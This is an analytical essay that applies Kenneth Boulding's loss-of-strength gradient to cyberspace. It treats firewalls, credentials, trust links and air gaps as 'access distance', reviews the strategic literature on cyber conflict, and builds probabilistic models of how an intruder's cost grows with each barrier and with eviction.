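# Firewalls, credentials and trust links as distance in cyberspace: do they weaken an attacker's reach?

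## Boulding's gradient and the barriers inside computer networks

The loss-of-strength gradient is the rate at which an actor's usable strength falls with distance from its home base. The economist Kenneth Boulding introduced the idea in 1962 in *Conflict and Defense*, a book on the general theory of conflict. Geographers, economists and scholars of international relations have since used it to explain how far a state can impose its will. An army uses up food and fuel as it marches and leaves troops behind to guard its route, so it arrives weaker than when it set out.

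The data in a cyber attack can cross an ocean in a fraction of a second at almost no cost, and some strategists conclude that cyberspace has no distance. But an attacker who can open a company's website from another continent can't necessarily reach its payroll, let alone the machines on its factory floor, because firewalls, logins and other obstacles stand in between. If passing each obstacle uses up some of the attacker's resources, then obstacles may weaken an attacker inside a network as distance weakens an army on land.

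### Strength and distance in the 1962 model

Boulding modeled the world as a line with two rivals on it, A and B, each with a home base. Anderton and Carter (2012), in *Geography and Technology of Conflict*, trace the model to earlier economic theory about competition over space, and they point out that a base need not be a capital city and could be a rebel group's mountain hideout. Each side is strongest at its base, where it has what Boulding called its maximum home strength, and its strength falls along a straight line with distance. The two lines usually cross somewhere between the bases, at the point where the rivals are equally strong. In the restatement by Adamson and Kimbrough (2018), in *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict*, that point is the border between A's territory and B's.

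In an invented example, the two capitals are 1,000 kilometres apart. A has a home strength of 100 and B has 60, and each loses 8 units for every 100 kilometres it travels. The border lies 750 kilometres from A's capital, where the two are equally strong. A has lost 60 units by that point and B, which has travelled 250 kilometres, has lost 20, so each has 40 left. In general, the border is shifted from the midpoint towards the weaker side by the difference in home strength divided by twice the loss per kilometre, which here gives 500 + 40/0.16 = 750.

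B is much weaker than A but is still safe at home, because A would arrive at B's capital with 20 units against B's 60. Boulding calls a state "unconditionally viable" if no rival can match it on its home ground. Pickering (2012), in *Proximity, maps and conflict*, reproduces one of the 1962 diagrams in which B fails that test, because A's line is still above B's peak when it reaches B's home. To achieve this in the example only by building up at home, A would need a home strength above 140.

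A can also push the border outward without adding to its total strength. Suppose it spends a peaceful decade moving 80 of its 100 units to a base 600 kilometres out. A force sent from home would have only 52 units left at that point. Losses are now counted from the forward base, and the border moves to 925 kilometres. Without the base, A would need a home strength of 128 to get the same border. Boulding had the Cold War in mind. According to *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016), he supposed that stationing forces in Europe was a more reasonable way to improve the relative strength of the United States than adding to its total power, though he attached disclaimers even to this conclusion.

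Demarest and colleagues also conclude from the model that B could pull the border towards A even when A had added more strength than B. This cannot happen if strength falls along straight lines that keep their slope, because the border then always moves towards whoever added less. It can happen if distance takes away a percentage of home strength. If A grows from 100 to 120 and B from 60 to 75, A has added more units but B has grown by a larger fraction, so under a percentage loss the border moves towards A. Any gradient raises the question of whether each unit of distance removes a fixed amount of strength or a share of what remains. Boulding assumed a fixed amount by using a straight line.

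### Did missiles and cheap transport flatten the slope?

Boulding himself soon argued that the gradient was losing its force. In *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century*, Boulding (1965) started from the premise that "bads" such as violence, like goods, cost something to move. He called "the further the weaker" an iron law of all organisation, though only beyond a certain point, and illustrated it with the German invasion of the Soviet Union. As the German armies advanced, their supply lines lengthened and they weakened, while the retreating Russians drew closer to their own supplies and grew stronger, until the two sides were equally strong for a time along a line that ran past Leningrad, Moscow and Stalingrad.

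Boulding argued that by the 1960s moving armies had become much cheaper and projectiles flew much further. He put the range of the deadly projectile at a few yards in the age of arrows, a few miles at the start of the twentieth century, a few hundred miles by the Second World War, and soon about 12,500 miles, which is half the earth's circumference and so the greatest range that can matter. The United States and the Soviet Union could each do unacceptable damage to the other without leaving home, so he concluded that unconditional viability had disappeared.

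The worked example gives the same result on a small scale. If the loss is halved for both sides, to 4 units per 100 kilometres, and nothing else changes, A arrives at B's capital with 60 units, which equals B's strength there. B has lost the margin of safety that distance gave it, even though neither side has gained or lost soldiers.

In a 2007 article in *Comparative Strategy*, Kieran Webb replied that distance still mattered. By then President George W. Bush had expressed a view like Boulding's later one, and it had become a reason to bring American forces home from foreign bases. Webb argued that war is competitive and no country remains a great power forever, so the United States could not withdraw its forward forces and expect to keep the same reach permanently. Much of his evidence concerned logistics. In the 1991 Gulf War, ships carried about 85 percent of the dry cargo sent to the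 theatre and aircraft only about 15 percent.

The argument is not settled. *Power, Parity, and Place (2025)*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, revisits an old dispute over whether evenly matched or unequal rivals are more likely to fight, and argues that scholars who forget the gradient misjudge the rivals' relative power. Webb and the later Boulding disagree partly because they have different things in mind. A missile only has to arrive, while an army must also stay and be fed. A network intrusion resembles both, since the first message only has to arrive, but the intruder must then hold one machine after another to get deeper.

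### Distance as whatever costs something to cross

Boulding's line measures distance in miles, but the same logic applies to anything that weakens an attacker. He made this point himself with city walls. In the age of spears, a wall cut an enemy's threat inside the city to almost nothing, however near the enemy's camp, until gunpowder made walls useless. In the flattened version of the example, A reaches B's capital at equal strength. If B builds a wall that takes 20 units of strength from any attacker who gets past it, A is down to 40 against B's 60, and B is safe again. At a loss of 4 units per 100 kilometres, the wall weakens A as much as 500 kilometres of road would.

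UCGIS's *Proximity and Distance Decay*, a reference entry on geographic information science, defines travel cost as a measure of separation based on what it takes to move between two places. Demarest and colleagues distinguish straight-line distance from cost distance, which counts the time, money and other resources a journey takes, and from risk distance, the point beyond which continuing would be imprudent. They add that a higher cost distance can shorten the risk distance, so a commander crossing difficult terrain should turn back sooner.

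Even on land, the distance between two states depends on how it is measured. Pickering built ten measures of the distance between states, covering 1946 to 2010, and argued that researchers should pick the one that fits their hypothesis. When Mexico and the United States went to war in 1846, their capitals were some 3,000 kilometres apart, but they shared a long border. Some of Pickering's measures are asymmetric, so the distance from A to B differs from the distance from B to A, which describes the position of a defender on a hilltop better than physical distance does. He also reports that Boulding thought in 1962 that one could construct a measure of strength, but had decided by 1989 that a "power" variable was "virtually impossible" to create. Applying Boulding's gradient to computer networks raises the same difficulty of measuring power.

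Adamson and Kimbrough add another kind of cost, a fixed fee for entering a fight. In their model, rivals spend effort on a prize, each wins a share equal to its share of the total effort, and effort costs more for whoever is further from home. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each unit of effort costs the near rival 1 and the far rival 3. In equilibrium the near rival wins three quarters of the prize and keeps 56.25 after paying for its effort, while the far rival keeps 6.25. If each must also pay 10 to enter, the far rival would lose money, so it stays out and the near one takes the whole prize. When Adamson and Kimbrough ran the contest with people in a laboratory, higher entry fees made exclusive territories more likely. Median behaviour followed the predictions closely, even in sessions where players were not told how effort turned into winnings. The result supports the model's account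 of costs, but it doesn't show that generals or hackers reason this way. The distinction between entry fees and the cost of effort is still useful, because a network intruder may also need a fixed amount of effort to get in and more for each move after that.

### Five kinds of barrier

A barrier, in what follows, is anything an attacker must get past to go further. Networks have five main kinds.

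The most familiar barrier is the firewall, a device or program that lets some traffic through and drops the rest according to rules. Organisations put firewalls at the outer edge of their networks and often inside as well. Segmentation means dividing a network into zones and allowing only chosen traffic between them, so that a receptionist's computer cannot open a connection to the payroll machine. How much a border between zones hinders an intruder depends on its rules, and one that lets almost everything through hinders them very little.

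An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. Operators use air gaps for equipment whose failure could hurt people or stop production. Data then crosses only when somebody carries it over on a drive or a laptop. Of the five barriers, this one is the most like a moat, but it ends as soon as someone connects a cable, as an engineer might do to avoid carrying data by hand.

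Credentials are whatever a user presents to prove an identity, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a code from a phone. Privilege levels determine what the account may do once logged in. An ordinary user can read a few shared folders, while an administrator can change settings on many machines or create new accounts. Distance inside a network therefore depends on the user's account as well as the network's layout. Two computers in the same room with no firewall between them can be far apart for someone with the wrong account, while a single administrator's password can give access to a thousand machines.

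A supplier that services a machine may have its own remote connection to it, and a software maker sends updates that its customers' computers install automatically. Both are trust links, meaning standing permissions by which one system or organisation accepts another's users, software or connections. Requiring such a link keeps strangers out, but anyone who controls the supplier's end can use it to get in.

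The last barriers are the borders between organisations. Two companies normally have separate accounts, administrators and security staff, and sometimes answer to different laws. A password from one should be useless at the other unless the companies share an account or a contractor.

### From the internet to a factory controller

An attacker somewhere on the internet might want to reach the controller that runs a soft-drink bottler's filling line. The controller is a small industrial computer that opens valves and starts motors.

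The first barrier is the firewall at the company's edge, which admits email, web traffic and staff who work from home. To come in as one of those staff, the attacker needs an employee's login, which is the second barrier. Suppose she gets one and uses it to take control of a laptop in the sales department. That laptop is her foothold, the first machine or account she controls inside the network. Moving from there to other machines and accounts is called lateral movement, and each move is a hop.

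The sales account gives access to little besides sales files, so the third barrier is a privilege level, and she needs an administrator's rights to pass it. With those she can move among the office computers, but the filling line is in another zone. The fourth barrier is the segment border between office and plant, where a second firewall lets only one reporting server through. The plant keeps its own accounts, so its login is the fifth. She is now on a computer in the plant control room, a few metres from the controller, but no cable connects them. This air gap is the sixth barrier.

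In a second version of the story, the company that built the filling line has asked for and been given a remote connection so that its technicians can fix faults at night. The plant no longer has an air gap, even if its drawings show one. An attacker who targets the builder must get through that firm's firewall and obtain a technician's login. The trust link then lets her cross the border between the two organisations and the segment border to reach the controller. She has passed two barriers, whereas the direct route had six. A shortcut is a trust link or shared credential that removes several barriers at once.

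Access distance is a working label for the barriers still between an attacker and a target, weighted by how hard each is to pass. The difficulty of the barriers matters as much as their number. If the line builder guards its logins carefully and the bottler does not, six easy barriers may take less effort to pass than two hard ones. An attacker can choose her way in, so the relevant distance is the length of the easiest route she can find.

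A machine the attacker controls is roughly equivalent to Boulding's forward base. From the sales laptop, she does not have to pass the outer firewall again, and she can go further from each new machine she takes over. Defenders can evict her by detecting her and removing her access. She must then start again, and the deeper she has gone, the more work she can lose.

It is less obvious what corresponds to "strength" in a network. An army tires and runs short of food as it advances, but a copied program works as well on the sixth hop as on the first, if it gets there. The time, money and rare skills needed to get there might change with depth, as might the chance that somebody notices. A barrier is also harder for some attackers than for others. An attacker who has met the same make of firewall before may pass it far more easily the second time, while the next army still has to cross the same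 kilometre of mud.

Two empirical questions remain. Does reaching a target in a network take more effort the more barriers are left to cross, or do shortcuts and reused skills keep the effort roughly flat once an attacker is inside? And does the effort rise for AI agents too? They can work through the night in many copies, so a barrier that mainly takes up a skilled person's time may hinder them very little.

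## What strategists say about distance in cyberspace

Strategists have mostly discussed distance in cyberspace by analogy with land, sea and air. Some hold that distance has disappeared, while others reply that network owners can restore it by adding barriers. Still others think an attack is difficult mainly because it requires skill, preparation and control over the result, wherever the target is.

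### The argument that range no longer matters

Sheldon (2011), in *Deciphering Cyberpower*, gave five reasons why attackers had the advantage over defenders, at least "for the time being". First, networks run on vulnerable protocols and open designs. Second, attacks seem instantaneous, and an attacker has to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. Third, range is not an issue as it is on land, at sea or in the air, because an attack can come from anywhere in the world. Fourth, victims often can't tell who attacked them. Fifth, modern societies depend so heavily on computers that attackers have plenty of targets. Sheldon linked range to speed, which makes sense for armies too, because a long march gives the defender time to prepare.

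Sheldon also thought that entry was cheap. A small group with modest funds and networked computers could take part, and most of the people who joined the attacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008 were non-experts who had downloaded ready-made software. This corresponds to a low entry fee in Adamson and Kimbrough's contest model. Sheldon added that deep expertise and billions in spending could still bring an advantage.

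Huntley and Shives survey several writers in *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace*, including Aucsmith. He argued in 2012 that cyberspace compresses time and space so far that geography vanishes, which leaves attackers free to choose when and where to strike. But he also argued that success depends on using a method the defender doesn't know. Attackers have to find new methods while defenders look for the same weaknesses, so even under this strong version of the claim, attackers can run out of them.

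*Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), by Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, argues that states are in constant contact with each other's systems because networks are always interconnected. Armies, by contrast, are usually apart until a state crosses a border. In the book's view, a state that waits for a crisis loses ground to rivals who exploit weaknesses every day, in steps too small to start a war. *How cyberspace affects international relations* groups the book with theories in which cyberspace shapes the behaviour of all states. It compares this influence to that of geography, such as the difficulty of projecting power across a vast ocean. Constant contact would instead make projecting power easier, because every state could reach every other.

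Gartzke (2013), in *The Myth of Cyberwar*, addresses the worry that attackers could use networks against powerful countries that are largely safe from attack by land. In *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* (2018), Max Smeets, a scholar of cyber conflict, quotes Gartzke's judgement that cyber war is unlikely to be the final arbiter between states and that analysts should not consider it apart from older forms of political violence. An intruder can't occupy a country through its networks. If a state needs soldiers to turn an intrusion into a lasting gain, those soldiers still face Boulding's gradient.

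### Contact at the edge and access to the core

In *Conquest in Cyberspace*, Libicki compares cyberspace to a party hall with private rooms. A guest who wants to join a conversation has to get to the hall (a physical connection), find the key to a room (a network address and password), and win acceptance from the people inside (getting people or machines to take a message seriously). Libicki argues that success at one stage doesn't bring success at the next. Constant contact therefore gives an attacker only the physical connection.

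Sheldon accepted much of this, because he too divided cyberspace into layers and wrote that control of one does not mean control of the others. His examples of cheap entry come from the outermost layer. The attackers in Estonia and Georgia flooded websites with traffic, which requires no login. Libicki's later book, *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), describes such floods as clogging the entryways to a system without getting into it, and calls them at worst a minor nuisance to organisations that can run without dealing with the public. The floods show that reaching a system's entryways is cheap, but they are weak evidence about the cost of getting inside.

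The claim that an attacker has to succeed only once fits a network with one barrier. On the direct route to the soft-drink bottler's filling line, she has to succeed six times, and a watchful defender can stop her by catching her once. If nobody is watching, she loses little by failing and can try again. So how far Sheldon's claim holds depends on the number of barriers and on whether the defender can detect and evict her.

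Constant contact does make it easy to reach somebody. Suppose an attacker tries the same method on 10,000 companies. She gets into one in 100, and at one in 50 of those the payroll machine has no further protection, so she gets two payrolls with very little effort. If she had wanted only the bottler's payroll, the same method would have given her a 1 in 5,000 chance. Distance may have nearly disappeared for a criminal who will take anyone's money, but it has not for a spy who needs one company's designs.

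Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett could accept this, since their theory doesn't require any single intrusion to go deep, and many shallow gains could add up to a shift in power between states. That is a reasonable claim about strategy, but it leaves open how much an attacker must spend to reach a core she chose in advance. Huntley and Shives add that getting through a border doesn't necessarily give an attacker the advantage, because the longer-term outcome of the conflict matters more. They cite the strategist Colin Gray, who expected network attacks to have some success but thought a country could absorb the damage and fight on, as Britain did under German bombing.

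### Terrain that owners can change

Libicki wrote in 2009 that there is "no forced entry in cyberspace", because anyone who gets in uses a pathway that the system produced. A mountain pass exists whether or not the defender wants it, but a system's owner can correct software flaws, which exist because a program follows its code even where that differs from what its designers intended. Owners can also decide whether outsiders may connect and on what terms. Libicki called it only a modest exaggeration to say that organisations are vulnerable to the extent they want to be. That understates how hard it is to find flaws, since he also says that systems are complex and growing more so.

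Gregory Rattray made a similar point in *An Environmental Approach to Understanding Cyberpower* (2009), which compares cyberspace with land, sea, air and space. He observed that mountains and oceans are hard to move, whereas people can switch parts of cyberspace on and off. Gray also saw cyberspace as a built environment that is largely what people choose to make it.

Huntley and Shives credit the political scientist Joseph Nye with the idea that defenders could reshape all of cyberspace in their favour, beyond adding barriers one at a time. Their most far-reaching example is redesigning the basic computer to store data and instructions in physically separate places, which would rule out certain types of attack. In Boulding's model, this would make an attacker's strength decline faster with distance everywhere, whereas a new firewall adds protection in only one place.

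In *Rise of a Cybered Westphalian Age*, Demchak and Dombrowski expected that after Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, states would protect their own zones of cyberspace and so start to draw borders there, which would make attacks harder. The title refers to the treaties of 1648, after which European states consolidated their control over their own territory. According to a summary in The Wilson Quarterly (2011), Demchak and Dombrowski predicted that even unwilling states would have to put up such borders, and that states would become responsible for attacks that cross them, whether or not they had approved those attacks.

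A national border is a weak barrier on its own, because an attacker who controls a computer inside the country is already past it. The rule about responsibility might matter more. If a government has to answer for attacks from its territory, it has a reason to stop its own hackers, which would hinder them before they reached any of the target's barriers.

### Why owners keep opening the way

Libicki described the opposite trend in *Conquest in Cyberspace*. Power plant controls that people could once reach only on site had become, in theory, accessible from anywhere. Money-transfer networks, once self-contained, had mingled with the public internet and the telephone system. Owners removed these barriers themselves, presumably because the connections were useful.

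The bottler's trust link with the firm that built its filling line is an example. Suppose that an idle line costs the bottler 5,000 dollars an hour, that it breaks down ten times a year, and that a technician needs four hours to drive there. Keeping the air gap costs 200,000 dollars a year in idle time, whether or not anybody attacks. If an attack through the remote connection would cost 3 million dollars and has a 2 percent chance of happening in any year, the expected loss is 60,000 dollars a year, so the bottler does better by opening the connection. It would keep the air gap only if the yearly chance of an attack rose above about 6.7 percent, or if it had to pay for harm to others.

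Private companies own most of the critical infrastructure in the United States. Libicki warned that if the government announced it would treat cyber attacks as acts of war, these companies might escape liability to third parties and so have less reason to invest in security. He also wrote about "friendly conquest", in which someone with an attractive system draws others into exchanging information or granting access until they depend on it. For example, a bottler that has relied on remote repairs for ten years may no longer employ anyone who can fix the line.

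Owners are also limited by what their partners do. The bottler can cut the connection, but it can't make the builder's logins more secure. Huntley and Shives list burdens on defenders that other writers have identified, including private ownership of critical infrastructure, the need for reliable supply chains, and the many users who don't patch their software in time. They also report Libicki's judgement, based on US government spending around 2009, that it took far more than one extra dollar of defence to offset one extra dollar of attack. He still concluded that a good defence is usually the best defence.

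Unlike an army, which can't move the mountains it captures, an intruder can also change the terrain. With an administrator's rights, she can create accounts and alter the rules between zones, so what she does at one target may shorten the access distance to the next. Owners can add barriers, but they choose to pay for only some of those they could have, and they can lose control of them partway through an attack.

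### Key terrain, forward bases and Boulding

Military writers have tried to say which parts of a network matter most. US doctrine defines key terrain as any locality or area whose seizure or retention gives either side a marked advantage. In *Key Terrain*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Pantin (2017) asked whether this works for networks. He found that the doctrine refers to essential links and nodes but doesn't explain how to identify them. Raymond, Conti, Cross and Nowatkowski (2014) proposed a wider definition that also includes software, data, protocols and online identities. By that definition, an administrator's account can be key terrain even though it isn't a physical place.

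Pantin concluded that the concept of key terrain applies to cyberspace, with reservations. Commanders have to reassess key terrain constantly, it is key only under certain conditions, and it can be hard to tell whether anyone has seized it or still holds it. Unlike two armies on a hilltop, an intruder and the rightful administrator can use the same account for months without the administrator noticing.

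Applegate, in *The Principle of Maneuver in Cyber Operations*, comes closest to Boulding. He calls distance "virtually meaningless" in cyberspace and says that reach is almost unlimited. In his view, the limits are the scale of an operation and the attacker's ability to hide it from the enemy. But he likens gaining control of systems to building forward bases. A captured machine lets the attacker move the point of attack forward, hides which state is behind the attack, and may bring higher privileges relative to the final target. A forward base is worth having only if attacking directly from home is difficult, so Applegate rejects distance in kilometres but relies on something like access distance.

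According to the publisher RAND's summary of Libicki's 2009 book, however, nothing would be more misleading than to think that manoeuvre in cyberspace resembles manoeuvre elsewhere. Attackers can easily hide their identity, the damage is hard to predict or even understand, and attacks deplete themselves quickly. Depletion may distinguish cyberattacks from land warfare, but it is also a way of losing strength.

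No published work appears to apply Boulding's gradient to cyber operations. Doing so would require defining an attacker's home strength, choosing a unit of distance and estimating how much strength is lost per unit. Even the unit of distance is hard to agree on. Huntley and Shives contrast a "borderless" view, in which information flows everywhere quickly, with a "border-rich" view, in which the edge of every system is a border. Access distance belongs to the border-rich view. Huntley and Shives conclude that each view is useful for some questions and that a single rigorous framework would be hard to build.

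### Skill, preparation and control

Rebecca Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), thinks it is a mistake to ask whether cyberspace favours attackers in general. She compares one attacker with one defender, and for each she subtracts the cost of an operation from its value. The cost depends mainly on how well an organisation manages complicated technology. She argues that attackers often succeed because defenders manage their systems badly and attackers tend to have simpler goals. Precise physical damage is a harder goal, and she estimates that Stuxnet very likely cost its makers much more than it cost Iran. She also estimates that each side valued what was at stake roughly a hundred times more than it spent. Even a steep gradient won't stop an attacker who values the target that highly.

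In *No Shortcuts* (2022), a book about why states struggle to build military cyber forces, Smeets argued that a force needs people, ways to exploit weaknesses, tools, infrastructure and a working organisation, and that people matter most. Gray stressed that an attack needs detailed, up-to-date intelligence to succeed. Applegate inferred preparation in the 2007 Israeli air raid on a suspected reactor in Syria. Syrian radar went dark during the raid, so he reasoned that the Israelis must have had access to the air defence system before the aircraft took off.

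Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) compares cyber operations to subversion, in which an agent secretly turns an opponent's own systems against it. It argues that an attacker who gains speed, intensity or control tends to lose some of the other two. An intruder at a bottling company could copy some sales files within a day. To stop the filling line at a chosen hour without stopping anything else, she would need time to learn how it works, and the longer she stays, the more likely somebody is to find her. Maschmeyer studied the five major disruptive cyber operations in the Russia-Ukraine conflict up to that time and concluded that this trade-off had limited the strategic value of all of them.

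Huntley and Shives add two ways in which attackers lose the cyber weapons they have prepared. A weapon may stop working after one use because the victim finds and fixes the weakness it exploits, which they call perishability. It may also stop working before anyone uses it because an ordinary update removes the weakness, which they call obsolescence. These weapons are the nearest equivalent in this literature to an army's supplies. But an attacker loses them to perishability only when somebody discovers her method, so a deeper route uses up more of them only if it gives the defender more chances to notice.

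### Whether skill replaces distance or explains it

These accounts compete with the gradient only if the burdens they describe are the same for shallow and deep targets. The expense of building a cyber force is the same for both, because a state pays for recruitment, training and tools before it attacks anybody. But the need for intelligence grows with depth, since an attacker who has to pass six barriers must learn about more systems than one who has to pass two. The risk of discovery also grows if each hop gives defenders another chance to detect the attacker. Where burdens increase with depth, skill and preparation explain why strength falls with distance.

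Large fixed costs can also hide a gradient. Suppose each barrier takes 20,000 dollars of staff time, and an intelligence agency also spends 100,000 dollars per operation on overhead. A target behind one barrier costs the agency 120,000 dollars and a target behind six costs 220,000, less than twice as much. A criminal gang with an overhead of only 1,000 dollars pays 21,000 for the shallow target and 121,000 for the deep one, almost six times as much. Each extra barrier adds the same dollar amount for both attackers, but the agency will hardly notice it. If AI agents cut the staff time to 2,000 dollars per barrier and overheads stayed the same, the deep target would cost the agency only 10 percent more than the shallow one, while the gang would still pay more than four times as much.

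Maschmeyer's trilemma and Slayton's point about precise damage fit the gradient less well, because they concern what an attacker wants to do once inside. Copying a file is a simple task however many barriers protect it, and damaging a machine in a controlled way is a hard one even if the machine is connected directly to the internet. The effects of barriers and task difficulty are hard to separate in practice, because organisations tend to put the machines that can do physical harm behind the most barriers. If an attacker spends a year on a factory controller and a week on a web server, the extra time could come from the barriers, the difficulty of the task, or both. A fair test would compare attackers with the same task at different depths.

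## A model of how cost rises with each barrier

We can rarely compare the same task at two depths in real intrusions, but we can do so with a simple model. Suppose an attacker must pass ten barriers in a row to copy a file. Each attempt at a barrier has the same cost and succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. These are strong assumptions, and the probabilities in the worked examples below are illustrations, not measurements. Still, the model is enough to show that how much depth adds to her total cost depends mostly on what happens to her after a failed attempt.

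### What a failed attempt costs

If nobody notices the attacker's failed attempts, she keeps her progress and tries again at the same barrier. Let E be the expected number of attempts she needs there. She makes one attempt, which fails with probability 1 − p and leaves her where she was, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E. Solving this gives E = 1/p, a result the mathematics website Cut the Knot derives the same way. For n barriers she needs n/p attempts on average, so at p = 0.5 she needs two attempts for one barrier and 20 for ten.

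Now suppose that every failure sets off an alarm and the defender evicts her, so that she has to start again from outside. Let C(n) be the expected number of attempts to get through n barriers. She needs C(n − 1) attempts on average to reach the last barrier, and then one more to try it. With probability 1 − p that attempt fails and she has to start over, which takes another C(n) attempts on average. Therefore C(n) = C(n − 1) + 1 + (1 − p)C(n), which simplifies to C(n) = (C(n − 1) + 1)/p. At p = 0.5, one barrier takes 2 attempts on average, two take 6, three take 14, four take 30, five take 62 and ten take 2,046. The general formula is C(n) = (p^-n − 1)/(1 − p), where p^-n means 1 divided by p^n.

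This is an old problem in probability, usually stated as how many coin tosses it takes on average to get ten heads in a row. Khare (2024), in *Generalization of Arithmetico-Geometric Series and the Expectation Value of a k-Run*, derives the expected number for a fair coin and k heads, 2(2^k − 1), and notes that this result is well established. Drekic and Spivey (2021), in *On the Number of Trials Needed to Obtain k Consecutive Successes*, give the full distribution for any p.

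The table gives the expected number of attempts to pass ten barriers. In the middle column, the defender evicts the attacker after half of her failed attempts.

| Chance of passing a barrier | Attacker keeps her ground | Eviction after half of failures | Eviction after every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 227 | 2,046 |
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 41.6 |
| 0.95 | 10.5 | 11.9 | 13.4 |

Eviction makes the number of attempts an attacker needs rise more steeply with each barrier, and it also makes skill matter more. If she is never evicted, raising her chance of passing each barrier from 0.5 to 0.95 roughly halves the attempts she needs. If every failure leads to eviction, the same improvement cuts them by a factor of about 150. For an attacker with a 0.95 chance, eviction after every failure adds fewer than three attempts in total.

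The two formulas also correspond to the two ways strength can fall with distance in Boulding's model. If the attacker keeps her ground after a failure, each barrier adds the same expected number of attempts, 1/p, so the total rises in a straight line. If every failure leads to eviction, each barrier stops a fixed share of the runs that reach it, which is half at p = 0.5. At that value of p, the expected number of attempts stays within 100 for up to 50 barriers in the first case and up to five in the second. Doubling the limit to 200 attempts raises these to 100 and six.

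Most defenders evict the attacker after some failures but not all. If a fraction d of failures leads to eviction, each further barrier multiplies the cost so far by r = 1 + (1 − p)d/p and adds 1/p. The total cost of n barriers is (r^n − 1)/((1 − p)d). At p = 0.5, evicting the attacker after one failure in ten raises the cost of ten barriers only from 20 to about 32. Evicting after half of failures raises it to 227, and evicting after every failure raises it to 2,046. In this model, a little monitoring inside a network therefore achieves little, at least against a persistent attacker.

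The steep column also depends on her learning nothing from being thrown out. Suppose she can get back through any barrier she has passed before in a single attempt, because the defender removed her access without fixing the weaknesses she used. She still needs n/p attempts to pass each barrier for the first time. After each failure at the tenth barrier she needs nine attempts to get back there, after each failure at the ninth she needs eight, and so on. Altogether she needs n/p + ((1 − p)/p) × n(n − 1)/2 attempts, which is 65 at p = 0.5. Eviction raises this to 2,046 only if the defender also closes the way she came in. The perishability that Huntley and Shives describe matters most here.

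### Shortcuts, safe footholds and privileges

The model can estimate how much a shortcut helps an attacker. Suppose one credential opens six of the ten barriers, and the defender changes it after each eviction. The attacker must steal the credential, which counts as one barrier, and pass the other four, so she faces five barriers instead of ten. At p = 0.5 with eviction after every failure, the expected number of attempts falls from 2,046 to 62. If she keeps her ground after failures, it falls only from 20 to 10. A shared password therefore saves the attacker far more attempts in a network whose defenders evict her after each failure.

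If the defender forgets to change the credential, the attacker has to steal it only once. If she steals it first, this takes two attempts on average, and the remaining four barriers take 30, for a total of 32. A credential that she can find only behind the barriers it opens saves her no attempts.

A safe foothold greatly reduces the number of attempts an attacker needs. Suppose she controls a machine behind the fifth barrier that the defender doesn't know about, so that every later eviction sends her back only to that machine. It takes her 62 attempts to reach the machine and another 62 to get through the remaining five barriers. The total of 124 is about a sixteenth of what the ten barriers take when each failure sends her all the way back. The reduction is this large because the losses from eviction compound.

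So far p has been the same at every barrier, but an intruder often gains privileges as she goes, which can make later hops easier, whereas Boulding's army weakens as it advances. The lecture notes *Reliability Chains* describe a suitable process, the success-runs chain, in which the chance of success may depend on how many successes have come before and any failure sends the process back to the start. If her chance rises in equal steps from 0.5 at the first barrier to 0.95 at the tenth, and every failure leads to eviction, she needs about 70 attempts. The seventh barrier adds the most, about 10.7 attempts, and the tenth adds only 4.5.

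The same ten barriers in the opposite order, easiest first, take about 160 attempts. If the attacker keeps her progress after a failure, the order makes no difference and she needs 14.4 attempts either way. If a failure evicts her, a hard barrier helps the defender more near the target than at the edge, because a failure near the target undoes more of her progress. An organisation that concentrates its protection at the outer firewall and lets administrators move freely inside has chosen the order that takes the attacker fewer attempts.

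### Attack graphs and mean effort

A row of barriers is a simplification, since an attacker usually has several ways to go. Researchers represent these routes with an attack graph, in which arrows are the steps an attacker could take and points are what she holds after each step. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces attack graphs back to Schneier's attack trees. In *k-Zero Day Safety*, Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013) review several ways of reducing such a graph to a number. One early proposal used the length of the shortest path to the target. A follow-up proposed counting the paths, on the grounds that the shortest length ignores how many others exist. Another used the average length of all paths. Wang and colleagues say the main weakness of these early measures is that they generally don't consider how severe or likely each flaw is. Measured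 by length, a path of two hard steps is shorter than a path of three trivial ones.

Dacier, Deswarte and Kaâniche (1996), at the French research laboratory LAAS, mapped a computer system as a "privilege graph" with weighted arrows in *Models and tools for quantitative assessment of operational security*. Each point is a set of privileges, and each arrow is a method by which someone with one set can obtain another. Many arrows are trust links that users created for convenience. If one user lets a colleague act in his name, and the colleague does the same for a third person, the third person can reach the first user's files even though he never trusted her.

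Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche, in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, attached a success rate λ to each arrow. They assumed that an attacker succeeds within effort e with probability 1 − exp(−λe), so the mean effort for one step is 1/λ. "Effort" combines the time needed, computing power, available tools and competence. Their measure, the mean effort to security failure, is the average effort an attacker spends before she reaches the target. Along a single path it is the sum of the 1/λ values, which corresponds to n/p for an attacker who keeps her ground. The model has no eviction, and the attacker always succeeds eventually if a path exists.

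When an attacker has several paths to her target, the effort she needs depends on how she chooses among them. Ortalo and colleagues rejected the assumption that she takes the shortest path, because she would have to know the whole graph in advance, and learning it would require the privileges she is trying to gain. They compared an attacker with "total memory", who keeps every untried option open, with a "memoryless" one, who considers only the options at her newest position and never goes back.

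In one example, a route has two steps with a mean effort of 10 each, 20 in all. A second route then opens, with a first step that also takes 10 and a second that takes 1,000. The attacker with total memory now needs slightly less effort, about 19.8, because she abandons the bad route once she makes progress on the good one. The memoryless attacker enters the bad route half the time and gets stuck there, so her mean effort rises to 510. Measured by her effort, the additional weakness has made the system safer. Ortalo and colleagues thought this behaviour might be unrealistic but said they lacked the data on real attackers to settle it.

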